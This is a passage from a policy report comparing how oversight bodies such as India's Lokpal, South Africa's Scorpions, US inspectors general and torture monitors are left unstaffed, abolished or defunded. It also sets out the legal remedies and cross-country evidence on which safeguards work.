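India's national anti-corruption ombudsman, the Lokpal, had far more public support. Politicians had been introducing bills to create one since 1968, and mass protests in 2011 pushed Parliament to pass a law in December 2013. The law came into force the next month, but the Lokpal had no members until March 2019.

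A vacancy on the selection committee blocked the appointments. The law gave places on the committee to the prime minister, the speaker of the lower house, the leader of the opposition, the chief justice or another Supreme Court judge, and an eminent jurist. After the 2014 election, the speaker recognised no leader of the opposition because the largest opposition party, Congress, held only 44 of 543 seats, and by convention a party needed a tenth of them. The government said it would have to amend the law before anyone could choose a Lokpal.

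Parliament faced the same problem that year with the committee that selects the head of the Central Bureau of Investigation, the national detective agency. It solved this within months by giving the seat to the leader of the largest opposition party. The equivalent amendment for the Lokpal went to a parliamentary committee with other, more contentious changes, and then stalled. The difference suggests the government was in less of a hurry to fill a post that could investigate ministers, although the extra changes explain some of the delay.

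The amendment was unnecessary because, as the Supreme Court pointed out in April 2017, the law already allowed the committee to act with a vacant seat. The government made the appointments almost two years later, after a contempt petition and a deadline from the Court. The prime minister could have convened the committee at any time. Congress's leader in the lower house also contributed to the delay in 2018 and 2019 by boycotting the committee's meetings, which the government had invited him to attend without a vote.

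Filling the seats didn't make the Lokpal effective. A parliamentary committee observed in 2023 that the Lokpal had not prosecuted a single person accused of corruption. Its first chairperson had retired by then, and an acting chairperson ran it from May 2022 until March 2024.

### India's police complaints authorities

In 1996 Prakash Singh, a retired police chief, asked India's Supreme Court to protect the police from political interference and make them more accountable. Ten years later, in *Prakash Singh v. Union of India*, the court ordered every state to set up police complaints authorities, one for complaints against senior officers and others in the districts for complaints against junior officers. Retired judges were to lead the authorities, and the government would have to follow their recommendations.

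Policing in India is a matter for the states, and the Court had said that its orders would apply only until legislatures passed their own laws. More than a dozen states passed police laws, and several created weaker authorities than the Court had described. Some put serving officials among the members or made the recommendations advisory. Other states issued an order to create an authority and then appointed nobody, or gave it no staff or office. In 2010 a committee the Court had appointed to check on progress reported that the states were largely indifferent.

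Some states never set up the body, and others set up one that lacked members, money or powers. State governments could have acted at any point. The Court could have punished officials for contempt, but it would have had to pursue dozens of governments at once, and many of them could point to a law or an order that looked like compliance.

### National authorities under the EU AI Act

The AI Act gave the EU's 27 member states until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce it. Every state needs at least one market surveillance authority, which can investigate AI products and order them off the market. It also needs a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the private bodies that assess some high-risk systems before sale.

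Most member states missed the deadline. Counts of how many met it differ because some include states that had only announced their choice of authority or published a draft bill, while others include only states with a law giving the authority its powers. Spain had opened a dedicated AI agency before the Act was final. In Germany, the coalition collapsed in late 2024, and an early election delayed the necessary bill.

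In most of these countries, the step that failed was creating the authority, which meant choosing an existing regulator and giving it new powers. National governments and parliaments could have acted sooner. The European Commission can take a late state to the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines, but such cases usually take years. Few governments disputed that an authority should exist, and they often had to settle which of several regulators would get the job, so the delay looks more like ordinary slowness than resistance.

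### Why the seats stayed empty

| Body | Who had to act | What happened if nobody did | Penalty for delay | Organised support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US privacy board | President and Senate | Seats stayed empty | None | Civil liberties groups |
| US Medicare payment board | President and Senate, after consulting congressional leaders | The health secretary would write any cuts | None | Very little |
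| India's Lokpal | A five-seat selection committee | Seats stayed empty | None until the Court stepped in | A mass movement, which faded |
| India's police complaints authorities | State governments, with judges proposing chairs | No authority, or one without members | Contempt of court, rarely threatened | Human rights groups |
| EU AI Act authorities | National governments, often with parliaments | No national enforcer | A slow court case | Little public interest |

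These five cases can't show how often mandates fail, because people wrote about these bodies because they failed, and boards that get their members on time rarely receive coverage. The torture treaty, with about one member state in six overdue, gives a better idea of the rate for one type of monitor.

A set of failures also can't show that a shared feature caused them. The governors of the US Federal Reserve also need a presidential nomination and a Senate vote, yet the Fed has kept a working board. Banks and investors would notice within days if it didn't. By contrast, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026) describes the privacy board as one of "two obscure government boards". Requiring several people to agree on appointments is probably most dangerous when few voters or businesses would miss the body.

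Comparisons within a case are more informative. After an election caused the same problem in two selection committees, India's Parliament quickly fixed one and left the other broken. This fits the prediction that governments are slower to staff monitors whose findings could embarrass them. Most governments were also late with their AI Act authorities, which counts somewhat against the prediction because those bodies would mainly investigate companies.

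The Medicare board differs from the other cases because many people sincerely thought it shouldn't exist. Elected politicians who refuse to staff a body may be doing what their voters want. But Congress could properly settle that disagreement by repealing the law, as it eventually did. Leaving seats empty achieves the same result without a vote that anyone has to answer for.

### Remedies

Holdover terms are the simplest remedy. A member whose term has expired stays until a successor arrives, so a slow Senate doesn't immediately create a vacancy. The privacy board's holdover, which is limited to one year, helps with short delays, but it could not have prevented the gap of 2008 to 2012 and did not protect Felten from dismissal. If holdovers are unlimited, a government that likes the current member can avoid nominating anyone else, and a member who can be replaced at any time has a reason to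 please the government.

Acting members can fill empty seats. The Lokpal law makes the senior member acting chairperson, which kept the body open for nearly two years but made it easier for the government to leave the post vacant. The main US law on acting officials doesn't cover Senate-confirmed members of boards that run independent agencies, so a president can't use it to restore the privacy board's quorum.

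A board can also delegate some of its powers before it loses its quorum. The US National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between workers and employers, regained its quorum in January 2026. In its first published decision afterwards, it said that its regional directors could keep using delegated powers if the quorum lapsed again, according to Mondaq's *The NLRB In April 2026* (2026). Delegation suits routine casework but suits a privacy board less well, because the difficult part of a privacy board's job is deciding what to investigate and whether to criticise the government, and staff who make those decisions have less protection than members.

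Court orders to fill these bodies have had mixed results. The Indian Supreme Court got the Lokpal appointed, but only nearly two years after its main ruling, and it had less success with the states. An order works best when it names one official, one act and one date. American judges have been reluctant to order even that much for the privacy board, and suspended the order that would have restored its quorum.

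Default appointment goes further, because it lets someone else fill the seat once a deadline passes. Under the UN's model rules for commercial arbitration, if one side fails to name its arbitrator within 30 days, the other can ask a neutral authority to do it. Under British company law, if a company that needs an auditor fails to appoint one, a government minister may do so. In both cases the reluctant party gains nothing by delaying, because it loses its say in the choice.

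The rule is harder to apply to a government. US law allows federal judges to choose a temporary chief prosecutor for their district when the Attorney General's interim choice has served 120 days without Senate confirmation. In July 2025 the judges in New Jersey used this power to replace the administration's choice, and the Attorney General promptly fired their appointee. A default appointment does little to keep a post filled if the government can dismiss the appointee the same day.

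The US Constitution adds another obstacle because it lets courts and department heads appoint only "inferior" officers, who have a superior below the president. The D.C. Circuit considers the privacy board's members principal officers because they report only to the president, so Congress probably could not let judges fill their seats. Congress could make the members inferior officers by putting them under a supervisor, but that would take away some of the independence it tried to give them in 2007. A state or country with different constitutional rules would have more freedom.

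The law can also give an empty body's work to someone else instead of filling its seats by default, as it did with the Medicare board. Obama's own health secretary would have received that board's power, which gave Obama one more reason to leave the seats empty. A substitute the government likes less, such as the opposition or a court, would push the government to make appointments.

Britain gives its government a more direct incentive to fill oversight posts. Under the Investigatory Powers Act of 2016, a minister's warrant to intercept communications normally needs the approval of an independent judicial commissioner. If the government left those posts empty, its own agencies would soon run out of valid warrants. The US privacy board, by contrast, reports on programmes that continue even when it has no members. Congress could change that by requiring a report from a board with a quorum before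 each renewal of Section 702, although a later Congress in a hurry could waive the requirement.

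## Case histories and court rulings: monitors abolished, dismissed or ended early

A government that dislikes a working monitor can leave its seats empty, ask the legislature to abolish or replace it, cut its money and staff, or dismiss its head. Some monitors exist only under an agreement between prosecutors and a company, and prosecutors can release the company from that agreement early.

### South Africa's Scorpions

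The Scorpions, formally the Directorate of Special Operations, were an anti-corruption unit inside South Africa's prosecution service. They gained their legal basis in 2001. Their investigators worked alongside prosecutors from the start of a case. They investigated powerful people, including the national police commissioner, Jackie Selebi, and the deputy president, Jacob Zuma. Courts convicted Zuma's financial adviser in 2005 and Selebi in 2010.

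At its December 2007 conference, the ruling African National Congress elected Zuma as its leader and resolved to close the unit. Prosecutors charged Zuma with corruption later that month. In 2008 Parliament passed the laws needed to close the unit, and in July 2009 a new police unit called the Hawks took over its work.

The party argued that the constitution calls for a single police service, and that investigators who work so closely with prosecutors lose their objectivity. A judicial inquiry under Judge Sisi Khampepe had found that the Scorpions gathered intelligence beyond their legal powers, but it recommended keeping the unit where it was, with closer political oversight of its investigators.

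The Scorpions' only protection was an ordinary law, which Parliament could repeal. Hugh Glenister, a businessman, challenged the repeal. In *Glenister v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2011), the Constitutional Court held by five votes to four that Parliament could close the Scorpions but had to replace them with an adequately independent body, and that the Hawks were not independent enough. The majority based this duty on the state's obligation to protect constitutional rights, which corruption undermines, and on the anti-corruption treaties South Africa had joined. The dissenting judges agreed that the state must fight corruption but thought the constitution left the method to Parliament.

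The majority accepted that an anti-corruption unit may sit inside the police and answer to politicians for its performance, as long as the law shields its investigations from their influence. It asked whether a reasonable, well-informed member of the public would trust the unit's safeguards. The Hawks failed this test mainly because their members had no special protection against dismissal and a committee of ministers could set policy guidelines for the unit's work. The majority did not need proof that a minister had interfered, because investigators who fear for their jobs may avoid sensitive cases without being told to.

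Parliament had 18 months to fix the law. It passed amendments in 2012, but in 2014 the court struck down several of the new provisions, including one that gave the police minister too much power to remove the head of the Hawks. A few weeks later the minister suspended the head, Anwa Dramat. A court ruled the suspension unlawful in January 2015, but Dramat left that spring under a settlement. The *Glenister* ruling led to better rules, and a court enforced them quickly, but the government still got rid of the man they protected. In 2024 Parliament created a permanent anti-corruption directorate inside the prosecution service, an arrangement much like the one it had abolished.

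### Hungary's data protection commissioner

Hungary's parliament elected András Jóri as data protection commissioner in 2008 for a six-year term. Among other things, he objected to how the government handled voters' personal data in a questionnaire it mailed to them in 2011. A new constitution that took effect in January 2012 replaced his office with a new authority, and the government chose someone else to run it. Jóri lost his job almost three years before his term was due to end.

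The government said it was replacing a commissioner who reported to parliament with an authority that had stronger powers to enforce the law. The change had some merit, since many European countries have such an authority. National law could not protect Jóri, because the government had enough seats in parliament to rewrite the constitution. But an EU directive required data protection supervisors to act "with complete independence", and the European Commission took Hungary to court.

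In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the EU's Court of Justice held that a country may reorganise its data protection supervisor's office but must let the current supervisor finish the term. If a government could end terms early by reorganising, supervisors would have reason to please it in advance, which the judges called "prior compliance". They did not have to decide whether Hungary had meant to punish Jóri, the supervisor it removed, because the threat of early removal affects his successors in the same way whatever the motive. Hungary could easily have avoided the breach by appointing Jóri to lead the new authority until 2014, or by delaying the change.

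Hungary argued that reinstating Jóri would mean cutting short the term of the new authority's head, which would repeat the breach the Commission complained of. The ruling came 27 months after Jóri lost his post and less than six months before his term would have ended. He later received compensation, and his successor stayed in the job.

### Taking away money and staff

Hungary had already used a simpler method on its Fiscal Council, a public finance watchdog that parliament created in 2008. The council had three members with nine-year terms and a staff of a few dozen economists, who published independent estimates of what the government's plans would cost. In autumn 2010 the council criticised the new government's 2011 budget, partly because the government had not explained the assumptions behind it. Within weeks parliament removed nearly all of the council's funding and closed the office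 where its staff worked.

Supporters of the cut presented it as a saving, and a new council with the same name soon replaced the old one. Its members were a chair chosen by the country's president, the governor of the central bank and the head of the state audit office. Since 2012 parliament has needed this council's consent to pass a budget, a power the first council lacked. Its formal powers are among the strongest of any fiscal watchdog in Europe. However, it began without the economists who had produced the first council's independent estimates, and its veto is less useful if it has to rely on others for its numbers. The original members' nine-year terms did not protect them, because parliament could change the law that set those terms.

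The US Department of Homeland Security made similar cuts in March 2025 without changing any law. It dismissed nearly all the staff of three internal oversight offices, roughly 300 people. The Office for Civil Rights and Civil Liberties investigated complaints about the department's treatment of people, including immigrants. The detention ombudsman inspected immigration detention centres and helped detainees with complaints. The third office helped people who had problems with their visa or citizenship applications. The department said the offices obstructed immigration enforcement and added bureaucracy.

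Congress had created all three offices by statute, so the department could not lawfully close them. After advocacy groups sued in April, the department told the court that the offices would stay open and that it would assign people to the duties the law requires. It restaffed them at a small fraction of their earlier size. The law set no minimum number of staff or inspections, which made it much harder to show that a tiny office was breaking it.

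In October 2026, Bill Pulte, director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency, planned to cut the following year's budget for the agency's inspector general by more than 60 percent, according to Talking Points Memo's *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*. The office's staff told Congress that it would lose 70 to 80 percent of its employees and have to stop nearly all criminal investigations. The office had earlier handled an inquiry into whether Pulte improperly obtained the mortgage records of Democratic officials. Talking Points Memo describes the cut as retaliation, which the sequence of events makes plausible but doesn't prove. Whatever the motive, an inspector general is in a weak position if the person under investigation can propose the office's budget.

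### The inspectors general

Four days after taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general. According to TribLive, they included all but two of the cabinet departments' inspectors general, and each received the same two-sentence email that gave "changing priorities" as the reason. *Who watches the watchdogs?* (Newhouse, 2026) reported that the number dismissed had risen to nearly 20 by June 2026. Inspectors general identified about $93 billion in possible savings in the 2023 budget year, by their council's count, although agencies don't act on every recommendation.

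US law requires a president to explain the dismissal of an inspector general, but has never required proof of misconduct. According to The Washington Times (2025), Trump dismissed two inspectors general in 2020, saying only that he had lost confidence in them, and Congress responded by tightening the law in 2022. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a rationale "including detailed and case-specific reasons" (quoted in Law & Crime). In theory, the notice gives Congress time to object, and having to write down a reason may deter a president from dismissing an inspector general for a bad one. Congress received neither the notice nor the reasons for the dismissals in January 2025.

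Eight of the dismissed inspectors general sued. Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled in September 2025 that it was "obvious" the president had broken the law, and called the arguments for reinstatement compelling, according to FedManager's *Federal Judge Rules President Trump Violated Law in Firing Inspectors General*. But she refused to reinstate the inspectors general.

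A court grants an injunction only to prevent harm that money cannot repair. Bloomberg Law's *Inspectors General Fired by Trump Denied Order to Resume Work* (2025) reports that the judge did not consider being unable to work for 30 days to be harm of that kind. If she had reinstated the inspectors general, the president could have given proper notice and lawfully dismissed them a month later. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reports that she had pointed out at an earlier hearing that he could also put them on leave in the meantime.

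This reasoning is hard to fault on the eight plaintiffs' losses, but it overlooks the harm to the public. The notice period exists so that Congress can react before a dismissal takes effect, and back pay for an inspector general does not restore that chance. Judge Reyes told the parties in March 2025 that she was uncomfortable with letting the president break the law without consequence. The president was already choosing replacements by then, and between March and May he nominated new inspectors general for four of the eight agencies.

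Judge Reyes did not decide whether the plaintiffs could win other remedies, such as back pay, and paused the case until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for the next stage, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Eighteen months after the dismissals, no court had made a final ruling on whether the notice rule is constitutional.

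### Corporate monitors

A company that faces prosecution in the United States, for example for bribing foreign officials, often settles by paying a fine and promising to improve its internal controls, the procedures that make sure its staff follow the rules. Prosecutors sometimes also require it to accept an outside monitor, usually a lawyer with a team of accountants, for two or three years. The company typically proposes the candidates and always pays for the monitor. The monitor reports to the prosecutors, who normally keep the reports confidential.

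The commodities company Glencore agreed to two such monitors in 2022, when it pleaded guilty in the United States to a long-running foreign bribery scheme and to manipulating fuel oil prices. The Justice Department ended both monitorships in spring 2025, more than a year early. Because the reports are secret, outsiders can't judge whether the monitors had finished the important work or had just begun to find problems.

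In May 2025 Matthew Galeotti, head of the department's Criminal Division, made this reluctance official policy. In a memorandum, he told prosecutors to impose a monitor only where the benefits outweigh the cost and the burden on the business. They should consider how likely the company is to offend again, whether another regulator already oversees it, and how good its own controls have become. Any new monitor must work within an approved budget, with a cap on hourly rates. The division also reviewed each of its existing monitorships and ended some early.

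The memorandum's complaint about cost is serious. A monitor can cost a company tens of millions of dollars, and one who bills by the hour has an incentive to expand the job. A budget cap addresses that problem directly. Early release is harder to defend on cost alone, because the company accepted the expense as part of its punishment, often to avoid a trial.

No statute required these monitors, so only the settlement protected them. A standard settlement lets the department shorten the monitor's term if it decides circumstances have changed. Judges have little power to object. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit held that a judge may not reject a deferred prosecution agreement because its terms seem too lenient. The two parties to the settlement can therefore agree to drop the monitor, and the crime's victims have no say.

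### What *Slaughter* decided

The US Constitution does not mention the dismissal of officials, except by impeachment. From 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to bar presidents from dismissing members of some independent commissions except for reasons such as neglect of duty. The Court began to narrow that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), a case about the board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission could remove the board's members only for good cause, and the Court assumed that the president could remove the commissioners only for good cause too. The Court found two layers of protection excessive and struck down the board members' protection, but it let the board continue.

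The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed the second kind of protection for most commissions. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The law allowed dismissal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Six of the nine justices held that this restriction violates the Constitution and overruled what remained of the 1935 precedent.

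Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president. Officials who use that power do so on the president's behalf, he reasoned, so the president must be able to dismiss them. He held that the Federal Trade Commission uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in the government's name. He concluded that the president could dismiss Slaughter without giving a reason.

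In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "grievously wrong", according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). She and two colleagues pointed out that nobody at the Constitutional Convention had debated dismissal, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection against dismissal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The dissenters objected to this too, asking why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

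Many laws also reserve some of a commission's seats for members of the other party. Texas Public Radio reports that the ruling effectively ends this requirement for the Federal Trade Commission, because a president can dismiss the other party's members and leave their seats empty.

The ruling leaves open whether it covers bodies that only investigate and report. Roberts repeated an older distinction between the power to sue people, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may help Congress to legislate. He added that an agency with no executive power "need not fall within the rule". A body that only monitors might therefore keep its protection from removal, but Congress would have to write that protection explicitly into law, which it failed to do for the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board.

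The other open question is how far *Slaughter* applies to lower officials, both inferior officers and ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and could give the president direct control over nearly all federal employees. An early test came in October 2026 with *Comey v. United States Department of Justice* (Furman, 2026), a case about the dismissal of Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor whose father, the former FBI director James Comey, is an opponent of Trump. The judge rejected the government's argument that *Slaughter* lets the president ignore civil service law, noting that the ruling does not apply to inferior officers, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ 'unlawfully' fired Maurene Comey*. The Justice Department said it would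 appeal.

### Designing a new oversight body in the United States

After *Slaughter*, Congress has to choose between giving a new federal body strong powers and protecting its leaders from dismissal. If the body can write rules, impose penalties or take companies to court, the president can probably dismiss its leaders at will. A new federal agency that licensed auditors of AI systems would almost certainly have such powers. Congress may still be able to protect the leaders of a body that can only investigate and publish its findings, but that body would depend on others to act on them.

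Congress could also place a monitor in its own branch, as it did with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. The office's head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove him. But the Supreme Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws, so the office can criticise an agency but cannot give it orders.

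The Congressional Research Service lists other ways to restrain a president who controls a commission. Congress could require a quorum before the commission acts, or a supermajority that includes members of the minority party. These rules suit regulators better than monitors. A president who wants an agency to act must keep enough members in place for a quorum, but the same rule lets a president silence a monitor by dismissing a few members. A better rule for a monitor might let any remaining member, or even the senior staff, publish a report.

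Civil service protection could matter more than before. If Judge Furman's reading is upheld on appeal, the president could replace the head of an oversight body but not freely dismiss its investigators. A new head can still cancel their projects or block publication. But experienced staff who can't lose their jobs for a finding are more likely to record it, and Congress can ask to see it.

The ruling interprets the federal Constitution's rules for the president, so it doesn't stop a state from protecting members of a state oversight body from dismissal. It also doesn't affect a private auditor that a company is legally required to hire. The president cannot dismiss that auditor, though the company may be able to.

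### When ending a monitor is justified

Legislatures sometimes have good reasons to close a monitor. The best American example may be the independent counsel, a special prosecutor for crimes by senior officials. Congress created the position in 1978 after the Watergate scandal. The attorney general could dismiss an independent counsel only for good cause, and the Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1988. In 1994 Kenneth Starr took over an investigation of a land deal involving President Bill Clinton. By 1998 he was investigating whether Clinton had lied about an affair. The counsel had one target, no fixed budget and little reason to stop. Congress let the law lapse in 1999 with support from both parties, and Starr himself testified against renewing it.

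That history shows the danger of mission creep, which applies to some of the cases above. The Scorpions exceeded their powers by gathering intelligence. The complaint about duplication at the Department of Homeland Security is also fair, because the inspector general inspects detention centres too. But overlapping monitors can be useful, since one may catch what another misses, and a detainee with a complaint about medical care needs faster help than an audit usually provides.

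In 2010 the British government announced that it would abolish the Audit Commission, which appointed the auditors of English local councils, to save about £50 million a year. The commission closed in 2015, and councils could then appoint their own auditors or join a collective scheme, which most did. By September 2023 only about 1 percent of local bodies had published audited accounts for the previous financial year on time. Stricter auditing standards and a shortage of firms willing to do the work contributed to the delays, but abolition had also left nobody in charge of the whole system. The government has since decided to create a new Local Audit Office.

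The most principled argument, which Roberts makes in *Slaughter*, is about democratic control. He argues that when one elected president is responsible for the executive branch, voters "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He adds that officials who are free of the president are still subject to politics, because Congress gains influence over them instead. This argument is strong for an agency that regulates private companies, because voters who dislike its rules should be able to change them by electing someone else.

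The democratic argument counts heavily against independent regulators but much less against independent inspectors who monitor the government itself. Voters can punish a president for misconduct only if they hear about it, and a president who can dismiss the inspectors has some control over whether voters hear. Inspectors who only report also take no decisions away from elected officials. *Slaughter* leaves open how far the law will reflect this difference between regulators and inspectors.

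Several facts help distinguish honest reform from retaliation. Honest reformers can usually say who will do the work afterwards, and they have little reason to object if the current office-holder finishes the term. The change is also more credible if an outside review recommended it or if it takes effect after the next election. By these tests, ending the independent counsel looks honest. Closing the Scorpions looks worse, because the judicial inquiry had recommended keeping them and the party's new leader was one of their targets. Creating a new data protection authority in Hungary may have been reasonable, but it didn't require removing Jóri.

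### What statutory footing protects against

| Official or body | Lost the post | Court ruling | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorpions | July 2009 | March 2011 | 20 months | Stayed closed; Parliament had to strengthen the Hawks |
| András Jóri | January 2012 | April 2014 | 27 months | Compensation |
| Eight inspectors general | January 2025 | September 2025 | 8 months | Law broken, but no reinstatement |
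| Rebecca Slaughter | March 2025 | June 2026 | 15 months | Dismissal lawful |
| Maurene Comey | July 2025 | October 2026 | 15 months | Reinstatement on paper, with back pay |

None of these people got the job back for good. Even Comey's victory was mainly financial. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that her reinstatement and back pay run only until December 2025, when she took another job. She still did better than the inspectors general, because a court can only restore what the law guaranteed. She was entitled to keep her post unless the government proved a good reason to remove her, while the inspectors general were entitled only to a month's notice.

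The Department of Homeland Security had to keep its three offices open because a statute required them, while the Justice Department could release Glencore from its monitor without asking anyone. A statute also gives outsiders grounds to sue, and a lawsuit can expose a cut that would otherwise attract little attention.

A later statute can remove any protection that a statute gives a monitor. In South Africa the protection came from the constitution and in Hungary from EU law, neither of which parliament could simply repeal. Even so, South Africa did not have to keep the Scorpions, only to have some independent anti-corruption body, and Hungary could abolish Jóri's office as long as it respected his term.

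A law that only requires an office to exist also does not give it enough money or staff to do its work. Drafters can make neglect easier to prove by setting duties that someone can count. If Congress had required the detention ombudsman to inspect every large detention centre twice a year and publish the results, a judge could have compared the number of inspections with the number required. A handful of staff can much more easily claim to have met a duty to "conduct inspections".

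## Comparisons across countries: which formal safeguards go with better results

Case histories show how monitors fail, but not whether monitors with better legal protection usually do better work. To find that out, researchers have compared different countries' national human rights institutions, bodies that visit places of detention, and fiscal councils, which check governments' budget plans. In each field, stronger safeguards tend to go with better results, though it is hard to tell how much of the difference the safeguards caused.

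### The Paris Principles

A national human rights institution is a public body, usually a commission or an ombudsman, that promotes human rights and reports on abuses in its own country. It can normally investigate and advise but not give the government orders. These institutions have spread to almost 120 countries since the UN began promoting them in 1993, according to Linos and Pegram (2017), in *What Works in Human Rights Institutions?*

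The UN's standards for national human rights institutions are the Paris Principles, which a workshop in Paris drafted in 1991 and the General Assembly endorsed in 1993. Under the Principles, a constitution or statute should set out the institution's powers. Members should serve fixed terms and come from different parts of society, and the institution should have enough money to hire its own staff and stay independent of the government. It should be free to choose its subjects, obtain the documents it needs and address the public directly. The power to handle complaints from individuals is optional.

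The Principles aren't binding, but a committee of the institutions' own global alliance grades each institution against them. An A means full compliance and a B partial compliance. Institutions with an A may speak at the UN Human Rights Council. The committee reviews them every five years and can take the A away. Linos and Pegram list downgrades in Sri Lanka, Honduras, Thailand and Venezuela between 2007 and 2015.

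The grades are an imperfect guide to performance. Qatar's institution kept its A grade even though Alkarama, a human rights organisation, said it lacked independence from the executive. In 2015 the committee called the Palestinian institution effective, despite being concerned that the institution had no proper statute supporting it.

### Safeguards in less democratic states

Linos and Pegram recorded each institution's formal rules, including protections for its independence and powers such as complaint-handling. They looked for a statistical link between these features and the institutions' effectiveness, and also used case studies and interviews. Their data also covered each country's level of democracy, human rights record, wealth, trade and armed conflicts, which could all affect an institution's performance.

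They concluded that formal safeguards "contribute greatly" to effectiveness, even in authoritarian states and states in transition to democracy. The result did not depend on exactly where they drew the line between democracies and other states. The finding counts against the prediction that legal safeguards do more where courts or an opposition can enforce them. One possible explanation is that even an authoritarian government is harmed by openly breaking its own law, particularly if foreign donors and other governments are watching. Such a government may also want to hear complaints about its local officials.

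Complaint-handling was particularly useful, which Linos and Pegram attribute to the broad support it helps an institution build. A commission that only publishes reports may be known mainly to lawyers and activists, whereas one that gets a pensioner's payments restored has helped someone who may object if the government tries to close it.

One of their cases is Peru, where the ombudsman's office opened in 1996 under President Alberto Fujimori, who had shut down Congress four years earlier. The ombudsman took complaints from across the country and served on a commission whose work led to pardons for several hundred people wrongly imprisoned for terrorism. The office also investigated sterilisations that state health workers had carried out without proper consent, and criticised the conduct of the 2000 election.

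Peru's constitution gave the ombudsman a five-year term and required a two-thirds vote of Congress for dismissal. Fujimori's party held 67 of the 120 seats, 13 short of two-thirds. But legal protection probably wasn't the whole reason the office survived. In 1997 the same Congress removed three constitutional judges who had ruled against Fujimori running for a third term, even though the constitution protected them too. Public support and foreign funding may have made the ombudsman riskier to attack.

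Accreditation grades partly reflect the safeguards themselves, because the committee examines an institution's founding law as well as its work. A country with good safeguards on paper can therefore get a better grade even if its institution achieves no more than others. Linos and Pegram draw on the accreditation records, and to the extent that any measure of effectiveness relies on these grades, some of its correlation with safeguards is automatic.

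Cole and Ramirez avoided this problem in a 2013 study by looking at human rights conditions themselves, from 1981 to 2004. They found that countries with a human rights institution later had less torture, killing and other physical abuse by the state, but no better record on civil and political rights. This finding supports the view that these institutions do some good, but it is weaker evidence about which safeguards are responsible.

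### The right to visit without warning

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, which the UN adopted in 2002 and which took effect in 2006, gives monitors unusually strong rights of access. Each member state must set up a national monitor, which can visit any place where the authorities hold people or may be holding them, including prisons, police cells, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres.

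The monitor chooses which places to visit and whom to interview, and may speak to detainees in private. It can also demand information on how many people the state holds, where it holds them, and how they are treated. The state may not punish anyone for talking to the monitor, even if what they say is false. The state must also publish the monitor's annual report.

The treaty doesn't contain the word "unannounced", but the Subcommittee infers a right to visit without warning from the monitor's freedom to choose, and in its guidelines it tells states to allow such visits at all times. It would be better for a law based on the treaty to state the right explicitly, because a prison governor who wants a day's notice may otherwise dispute what the treaty implies. Notice gives staff time to move an injured prisoner or clean a cell, much as English hospitals became cleaner during inspection periods.

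### Torture in 16 countries

In *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley examined 16 countries from 1984 to 2014, including Chile, Georgia, India, Norway, South Africa and Turkey. The Association for the Prevention of Torture, which had campaigned for the Optional Protocol, commissioned the research.

Carver and Handley needed a measure of torture. They rejected the existing international indices, which rely heavily on annual human rights reports, because the indices showed too many changes that hadn't happened. For example, a country can appear to get worse when it starts letting investigators in. They built their own score by checking such reports against other documents and interviews, as they explain in a post on International Law Observer. The score combined how often torture occurred, how widespread it was within the country and how severe it was, and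 left out lesser ill-treatment.

According to the Asia Pacific Forum, the researchers then scored 66 preventive measures, grouped into detention safeguards, prosecution of torturers, monitoring, and complaints bodies. Each group had separate scores for law and practice, so a country that guaranteed access to a lawyer but rarely allowed it would score well on law and badly on practice.

| Group of measures | Examples | Link with less torture |
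|---|---|---|
| Detention safeguards | Telling the family; access to a lawyer and an independent doctor | Strongest, especially for what police did in practice |
| Prosecution | Investigating and charging torturers | Clear, but weaker than detention safeguards |
| Monitoring | Independent visits to places of detention | Clear, but weaker than detention safeguards |
| Complaints bodies | Ombudsmen and police complaints offices | None that the study could detect |

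It makes sense that detention safeguards have a strong effect, because the risk of torture is often highest in the first hours and days after an arrest. A rule that every suspect sees a lawyer before questioning protects each of them, whereas a team that visits a police station one day a year will miss almost everyone held there. The Asia Pacific Forum's summary nonetheless lists unannounced visits among the most effective measures, along with detention safeguards and prosecution.

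The study is limited evidence for the Optional Protocol. According to APT, the association that commissioned it, only two of the 16 countries had a working national monitor under the treaty, and only for part of the period. The finding on monitoring therefore comes mostly from other visiting bodies. It supports independent visits in general but can't show how much the treaty's stronger rights of access add.

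However, the ranking may understate what monitors achieve. APT reports that many improvements in detention safeguards began with a recommendation from a monitoring body. Suppose access to a lawyer cuts torture by 30 percent, and a monitor persuades half of a country's police stations to allow it. If the stations are otherwise alike, the monitor has reduced torture by 15 percent. But an analysis that compares only stations with the same safeguards would attribute the whole reduction to access to lawyers and none to the monitor.

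Petersen's *Factor interaction in prevention of torture* criticises the study for not analysing how the measures affect each other. For example, prosecutors may need a doctor's report before they can charge anyone, and the doctor may be in the police station only because a monitor insisted. This makes the ranking a poor guide to which measure a country could safely drop.

### Do complaints powers help?

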